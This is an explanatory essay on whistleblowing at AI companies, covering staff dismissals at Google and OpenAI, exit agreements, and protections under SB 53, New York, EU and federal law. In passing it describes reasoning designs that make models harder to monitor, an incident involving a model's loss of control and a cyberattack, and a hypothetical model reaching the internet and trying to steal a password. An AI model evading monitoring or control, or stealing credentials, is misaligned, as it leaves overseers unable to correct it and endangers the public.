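Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team. In November 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw the "stochastic parrots" paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had said, and wrote that she would discuss a date for leaving if Google did not meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the company's treatment of her and its work on diversity.

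Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect, and added that parts of her email to the group were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded that reviewers had checked his own papers only for sensitive material, never for how well they covered earlier research. He wrote that the easiest way to discriminate is to make strict rules and then decide when to enforce them.

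Mitchell used a script to search her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, since someone can break a security rule while gathering evidence of mistreatment.

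Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for the doubts that Gebru's departure had caused. The company reviewed what had happened and changed its procedures for sensitive departures, but did not publish its findings.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who worked on the superalignment team, has since said that he sent board members a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and that human resources gave him a warning for it.

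Aschenbrenner's alleged leak was a document of ideas about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive first. *OpenAI #8* relays that the only confidential material OpenAI pointed to was a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, a timetable the superalignment team had already made public. OpenAI also accused Aschenbrenner of not being forthcoming, because he couldn't remember whom he had sent the document to. thezvi points out that the company could have looked that up in the file's sharing record.

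Aschenbrenner's most serious claim is that OpenAI told him he would have received only another warning if he had not written the security memo. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that July that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. If Aschenbrenner is right, the leak gave OpenAI grounds to punish him, and OpenAI punished him more harshly in retaliation for the memo.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

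In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for life and from disclosing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested shares, as Kokotajlo expected to when he declined. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee stayed silent because of the agreement or because they had no criticism to make.

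Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some of which he had signed, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. Altman may have signed them without noticing those provisions, but other executives had signed the letters that threatened people with the loss of their shares.

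OpenAI never took anyone's shares, but that isn't very reassuring, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that people obey. Within a week of the first Vox article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reports that the company repeated the promise to US senators that summer, with an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. These are fairer to the employee, but the public still hears no criticism from either side.

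Like OpenAI, Anthropic had non-disparagement agreements with some people, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024. He said they were free to say they had signed, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" on 4 June 2024. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, were anonymous. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes, and asked companies to commit to four principles:

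1. Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested shares.
2. They will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. They will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
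4. They will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Companies had the most reason to resist the promise not to punish people who publish confidential information. An employee could decide alone that the other routes had failed, and a company can't undo the publication of a trade secret. The signatories partly met these objections by accepting that employees should first raise concerns through an anonymous process once an adequate one exists.

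Platformer complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. The signatories could reply that confidentiality agreements still bound them and were part of what they were protesting. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was important and said employees already had an anonymous hotline.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. According to Whistleblowers Blog, they alleged that the company's severance, non-disclosure and employee agreements were illegal. They said the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's permission before giving information to federal regulators and to give up their right to the payments regulators offer whistleblowers. Some of these terms applied to current employees, unlike those in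 the exit agreements.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. Press Herald (2024) reported that Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, asked for documents to prove that the company was not silencing staff. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, five other senators asked whether OpenAI itself forbade retaliation and gave whistleblowers a way to report problems, as it required its suppliers to do.

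The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders can't infer much from its silence about the complaint.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he helped write the company's safety strategy. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, and worked on alignment tests. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she helped lead work on safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe), and she coined the term "pacing", which the July petition used.

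All three cared about a problem called monitorability. Before answering, many models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought", which people or other models can read for signs of bad behaviour. A new design that did more of its reasoning without writing it down might be more capable but harder to monitor. Korbak had been investigating why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor.

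*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article in the *Hindustan Times*, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. During the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.

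Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He communicated with Greenblatt, who was helping METR, on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

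On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Investigators called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see messages with him. Some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired the three in separate meetings, all at 2 pm. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

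### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They recommended that OpenAI keep its September promise to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They also recommended that it keep its models monitorable and not go ahead with designs that reduce monitorability while safety depends on it. Finally, they asked OpenAI to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, with clear rules on how employees may work with those groups.

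OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They endorsed an industry-wide commitment to monitorability and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. They also said OpenAI forgave good-faith mistakes, which implies they did not think this case was one. According to an internal memo quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. As thezvi observed, OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it.

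The table lists the main disagreements, using statements from the letter, reports by Hindustan Times and KJZZ, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

| Subject | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | More than one violation of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond the matters in the letter | Pretexts; Balesni says OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests |
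| Explanation given | The company generally keeps employment matters private | Brief oral reasons and nothing in writing |
| Contact with METR and Greenblatt | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator | The contact was part of their jobs, and they shared nothing confidential |
| Signal | OpenAI had not approved it, but it was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
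| An executive's email | No objection to Wang's access itself | Wang had asked IT to remove the access, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Leak to The Information | OpenAI investigated the three and others | They were not the source, and the article undermined their own work |

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three researchers after an internal investigation, that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. Greenblatt denies giving any confidential information to The Information. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, who received it, or what harm it did, so outsiders can't judge whether firing them was proportionate.

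In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed for each person even though all three lost their jobs at the same time. The differences are weaker evidence than they seem, since an investigator who searches three people's messages for a leak may find three unrelated violations. But Wang's case is especially hard to understand because OpenAI said it had no problem with her access. The company may object to how she used it, or to something else.

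Balesni told followers that part of him hoped the episode was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If so, OpenAI neither set out to punish critics nor caught anyone doing something terrible.

The dismissals could frighten other employees whatever the motive. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is hardly a neutral witness, but employees who don't know what is allowed will sensibly be very cautious.

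### Questions from Congress

In August, before the dismissals, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and asked it to protect employees from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the letter. The lawmakers asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified their dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and they wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety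 information.

The lawmakers also raised a case in which OpenAI does not seem to have punished anyone. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the breach on the company's internal culture.

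As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the October letter. It may have replied privately, but Representative Casar's office posted the company's earlier answer, which Casar called "insufficient", and would probably have posted a new one too. The 20 lawmakers belonged to the minority party, so they could not force OpenAI to respond. That may change on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain subpoena power (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

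OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three fired researchers said the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove or disprove

A company can retaliate against critics by punishing them for real violations, as Le Roux's remark about strict rules suggests. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom often criticise it. Each year, 30% of the critics and 30% of the others break some rule about information, perhaps by using an unapproved app. The company investigates 50 of the critics and 50 of the other 900, and fires everyone it catches, which is 15 people from each group. Critics are therefore nine times as likely to lose their jobs (15% compared with 1.7%), though an outsider who looked only at the 30 people fired might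 think the company was being fair.

Impartial enforcement can easily be mistaken for retaliation, because safety researchers who work with outsiders have far more opportunities to break rules about outsiders. If half of them did so in a year and only a tenth of their colleagues did, a company that enforced its rules impartially would fire safety researchers at five times the rate of other staff. To distinguish this from retaliation, one would need to know whom the company investigated, why, and what happened to people who broke the same rules without criticising it. The company has this information, but the person it fired usually doesn't.

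The timing of Korbak's firing is also weak evidence of OpenAI's motive. He had been raising concerns for months, so almost any date would have looked suspicious.

Sometimes the two explanations for a firing are unrelated. In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Evidence that she opposed the plans would not disprove the complaint against her, but the complaint could be valid without being the real reason OpenAI fired her.

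Companies also have legitimate reasons to say little about a dismissal. A detailed explanation could reveal the secret they were trying to protect, invade a former employee's privacy or lead to a defamation suit. But saying little protects a company that has behaved badly, too. thezvi suggests that the Aschenbrenner case may have influenced how OpenAI handled the October dismissals, since telling Aschenbrenner exactly why it fired him had only made the company look worse.

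An independent reviewer with access to the investigation files could answer many of these questions without publishing secrets. Until one does, I think readers should treat retaliation at OpenAI in October as a serious but unproven possibility. The company's history with exit agreements is a reason to doubt its assurances, but it isn't evidence about what the three people did with confidential information.

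### Companies' own reporting channels

Frontier AI companies give employees official ways to raise concerns. OpenAI's published policy lets staff go to a manager, the human resources or legal teams, or an anonymous hotline. It forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith and states that employees may go to government agencies. In August 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how staff were using the hotline and what the company did with the reports, according to CapEdge. Their questions matter because outsiders can't tell from a policy whether employees trust it.

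Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets safety requirements for increasingly capable models. In the 2024 version, the company promised staff a way to report violations anonymously, protection from retaliation, and a way for reports to reach the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google forbids retaliation in its code of conduct, which ends by telling employees to "speak up" if they see something wrong.

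Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small team. If only six people have seen a worrying test result, a manager who reads an anonymous report about it can narrow the source to those six. Employees also need a way to raise concerns about the chief executive without going through management. According to Transformer, *The Washington Post* reported that employees had no confidential way to give information to the outside lawyers who investigated the board's dismissal of Altman.

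These channels also work better for broken rules than for bad decisions. If a team skips a required test, an employee can report it and someone can check, but an employee who thinks the whole company is moving too fast has no violation to report. The two people who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach didn't need a hotline to reach executives, who decided that speed mattered more.

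A hotline would not have helped Korbak and Balesni much, since they could already raise concerns with senior colleagues. They say they got into trouble over their contact with people outside the company, while OpenAI was still working out its policies for such contact. If OpenAI had written rules on what employees may tell an outside safety group, which apps they may use and whose approval they need, employees would be less likely to break the rules by accident. That would protect both the company's secrets and its staff.

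## Which disclosures does the law protect?

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that somebody has broken the law. They work well for a bookkeeper who discovers fraud, but much less well for a researcher who thinks an AI company is taking a terrible but legal risk. The signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter complained about this gap, and the United States has no general law that fills it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act lets people report "substantial and specific" dangers but covers only government employees. Most states protect private-sector employees only when they report a violation of the law, though New York is the exception.

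Suppose an engineer named Nora works on pretraining at a large AI company in San Francisco. She makes models more capable, while other people assess the risks. She comes to believe that the company is testing a new model without adequate monitoring, though nothing has gone wrong yet. Two OpenAI employees reportedly gave a similar warning before the Hugging Face breach. Nora could tell her manager, a regulator, an outside evaluator such as METR, or a journalist. Her legal position depends on whom she tells, where she works, and what her company has promised.

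### What SB 53 changed in California

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. It forbids employers to punish an employee for reporting something the employee has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. The employee can report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the authority to fix it. Until 2026 the section would probably have given Nora little protection, because no law clearly required her company to monitor a model during tests.

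The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gave the largest AI companies new legal duties, so employees can now report violations of those duties. It also lets some employees report extreme dangers even if nobody has broken a law.

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. They must follow that framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it.

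If Nora's company promises in its framework to monitor every model during tests, and she knows the monitors are off, the company is probably breaking SB 53. Section 1102.5 then protects her, like any other employee, if she tells her manager or the state attorney general. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this wider range of reportable problems the law's major success.

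But if the company promises only "appropriate" monitoring in its framework, Nora may have no violation to report. SB 53 sets no particular safety standard, so each company chooses how much to promise, and employees at a company that promises less have fewer violations to report.

### Reporting a catastrophic risk

SB 53 also protects "covered employees", whose job includes "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", when they report legal activities. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

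The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
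- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, and a fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion.

These limits exclude some serious dangers. If a covered employee expects a model to help a terrorist kill 40 people, the expected death toll is below the threshold. If a model contributed to hundreds of deaths in different places over a year, they might not count as a single incident. A $2 billion theft would probably fall outside the definition if a criminal personally directed the model, because the criminal would be supplying the human oversight.

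The law also specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely it must be, so an employee who sees a 1% chance of thousands of deaths can't be sure a court would call that risk "material". Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and expects them to make lawsuits long and expensive.

It isn't clear who counts as a covered employee either. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, because stealing a model's weights is one type of critical safety incident. A narrow reading might cover only the people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Safety researchers like the three OpenAI dismissed in October would probably qualify, but Nora, who only trains models, probably would not.

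Even if Nora did qualify, believing that monitoring was poor would not be enough. She would also need good reason to think that the next breach could be far worse than the Hugging Face breach. That breach involved both a loss of control and a cyberattack, but there is no sign that it injured anyone or did anything like $1 billion of damage.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger before anything has gone wrong. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, described the law more narrowly, reporting that it mostly protects employees only after somebody has come to harm. Past harm does appear in the law's definition of a critical safety incident, but that definition helps determine which jobs are covered.

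### Channels and remedies under SB 53

Covered employees can report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law does not list outside evaluators or journalists as recipients.

Each large developer must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation, and show the reports and its responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it. A worried researcher can therefore raise a concern with the board without going through an executive.

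A covered employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but must also have reasonable cause for their belief to be protected from retaliation. A researcher who reports something in good faith but without reasonable cause could be identified and then lose their job, and would have no claim under this part of SB 53. The law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who sent a report.

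SB 53's rules on proof give employees stronger protection. A fired employee only has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have fired the person anyway for legitimate reasons. Putting the heavier burden on the company makes sense because it holds the investigation files.

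A court can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other employees. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay their legal fees. Luskin complains that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or compensatory damages, although employees can combine its remedies with others in California law. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

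Outsiders don't yet know how many people have used these protections. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year, starting in January 2027.

### Why did lawmakers narrow SB 53?

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 limited the new protections to employees in safety roles. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". AI companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, so the amendments excluded some of the people most likely to find it from the new protections.

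An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft of SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would now need a "crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. The newspaper also compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover reports of safety hazards even when no law has been broken.

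It is hard to find out who asked for which change. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said soon afterwards that he could not recall many of the details. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, his communications director attributed the changes to discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

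Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise by arguing that if too many people had these protections, more would misuse them against companies, which were worried about their trade secrets. Wiener argued that SB 53 protects people who report a dangerous practice even if the practice is legal. Laws covering other industries had done this for years, but California's general whistleblower law had not. The amendments also left section 1102.5 unchanged, so nobody lost existing protection.

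Companies have secrets worth protecting from hackers and rivals, but this is a better reason to limit who receives a report than to limit who can make one. An OpenAI employee who reports to the attorney general is not giving secrets to a competitor. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. Since 2016, federal law has also protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

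Letting pretraining engineers report dangers to the attorney general would therefore put few secrets at risk. The office would get more mistaken and malicious reports and hold more sensitive information that someone might steal. These are real drawbacks, but aircraft and railway regulators already accept similar ones.

### New York

If Nora did the same job in New York, she would be much better protected. New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, relies on the state's existing whistleblower law to protect AI employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That law, Section 740 of the Labor Law, protects current and former employees and many independent contractors who report anything they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no threshold of 50 victims, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that significant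 harm to even one person can be enough.

The employee can report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislators as well as regulators. Before going to a public body, they must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or they reasonably believe a supervisor would destroy the evidence. If the company retaliates, a court can order it to give the employee back their job and lost pay, and can award punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful.

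Nora would still have to describe a specific danger. A general fear that superintelligence will kill everyone might not qualify. She would have a much stronger case if she reported that a particular model could reach the internet, that nobody was reading its logs and that it had already tried to steal a password.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. For example, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, an employee could report that one of the most powerful general-purpose models has weak cybersecurity, which would violate Article 55.

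The Directive covers contractors, suppliers and former staff as well as employees. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which matters in the AI industry because couples there often both work for AI companies. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and can report it inside the company or go straight to an authority. If the company then punishes the whistleblower, it must prove it had another reason.

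The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, launched a reporting channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a model's provider can send documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and is supposed to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

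The AI Office can also act on what it learns. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that since August it has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken a law, so a warning about a danger that breaks no law may lead to no action.

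Nora could use the European tool from San Francisco, but her main protection would be its confidentiality. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, says the Directive protects people from retaliation if their contracts fall under EU law. A colleague in Paris would have that protection, but might struggle to show that poor monitoring of an unreleased model breaches the AI Act, which generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. However, Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, including those that arise during development.

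The Directive does not cover Google DeepMind's staff in London because the United Kingdom has left the EU. But a 1998 British law protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

### Securities law

American securities law protects reports about AI safety mainly when a company has misled its investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It applies to Google and Meta, and would apply to Anthropic or OpenAI if either company listed its shares.

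The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including employees of private companies. The SEC can also pay them a share of any large fine that results. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from contacting the SEC about a possible violation. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's employment agreements relied on these protections.

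Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes how the SEC charged two investment advisers with exaggerating their use of AI. A company that falsely told investors it monitored every model might face similar charges if the claim mattered to their investment decisions. Nora could then report it to the SEC. If the company had told investors nothing about monitoring, securities law would probably not help her.

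Sarbanes-Oxley also shows how a narrow definition can leave employees unprotected. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that two of the senators behind the law complained that the Department of Labor had read it too narrowly. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases had failed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, eight years after passing it. California's law could cause similar trouble because it doesn't define the group of safety employees it protects.

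### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect Nora without requiring her to work on safety. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, who could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
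- a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, which is the kind of problem Leopold Aschenbrenner says he raised at OpenAI.

Employees could go to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to act. An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. A company could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

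Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They point out that no other federal whistleblower law has this test. If Nora's company answered her warning by adding one weak monitor, it could argue that it had responded appropriately and that she therefore had no protection. She would have to show both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and let employees report violations of state AI laws such as SB 53.

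They also want the bill to mention shares, because courts have not settled how to treat shares that haven't vested. Suppose Nora earns $400,000 a year in salary and another $1 million in vesting shares. The company fires her, and she wins her case a year later. If "back pay" means only salary, double back pay gives her $800,000, which is $600,000 less than she would have earned by staying quiet. She might recover the missing shares as compensation, but she couldn't count on that when deciding whether to speak. If "back pay" includes the shares, she gets $2.8 million.

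In late September 2026, after the bill had been pending for more than sixteen months, Grassley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and the attempt failed. Legal 500 listed the bill as still pending on 5 November, and it does not appear to have passed by early December. It is assigned to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, whose chairman received a letter supporting it from 22 organisations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

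In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave supporters their best chance of a vote.

Other federal legislation could change Nora's position in California. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a package in the House of Representatives would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The package's first draft, the Great American AI Act, included some whistleblower protection. Section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law, so if that section survived, it could protect Nora if she reported her company for breaking the new rules. How much that would help her depends on what the rules require.

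### New York City

The New York City Council has also considered whistleblower bills for AI workers, and heard from Jacob Coxon and other insiders in October 2026. The bills do not appear to have become law by early December. State law already lets people who work in the city tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial danger, so a city law would add most if it covered people whom state law leaves out, or reports made to someone other than an official.

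### Nora's options compared

The table assumes that Nora's beliefs are reasonable and that she reports them honestly. "Protected" means that she would have a legal claim if the company punished her, not that the company couldn't fire her.

| Law | Manager | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in her present job | Protected if she reports a violation, such as a broken promise in the company's framework | Protected on the same condition | Not protected | Not protected |
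| California, if she were a covered employee | Also protected if she reports a catastrophic risk | Also protected if she reports a catastrophic risk to the attorney general or a federal authority | Not protected | Not protected |
| New York State, if she worked there | Protected if she reports a violation or a substantial and specific danger | Protected, usually after she has tried a supervisor | Not protected | Not protected |
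| EU, if her contract were under EU law | Protected if she reports a breach of the AI Act | Protected on the same condition | Not protected, unless the company uses the evaluator as its reporting channel | Protected only in limited cases |
| US securities law | Protected if a listed company misled investors | Protected if she tells the SEC that investors were misled | Not protected | Not protected |
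| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if it passes | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately to a danger | Protected on the same condition; Congress also counts | Not protected | Not protected |

Nora's best option in San Francisco is to compare what she has seen with the company's published framework before she tells anyone. If she finds a broken promise, she can report it to her manager or the attorney general as a violation of SB 53. If she doesn't, she may have to rely on her manager's goodwill. Luskin notes that California courts also let people sue over a firing that violates public policy, but Nora would have to persuade a court that hers did.

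### Telling an evaluator or a journalist

An outside evaluator would often understand Nora's warning better than a state official would, and could tell her whether the monitoring was unusually poor. But evaluators are neither her managers nor a public authority, so American law gives her no clear right to confide in them. Some of the disputed contacts in OpenAI's October dismissals were with METR and a researcher helping it. Companies could fix much of this by giving employees written permission to raise safety concerns with a named evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

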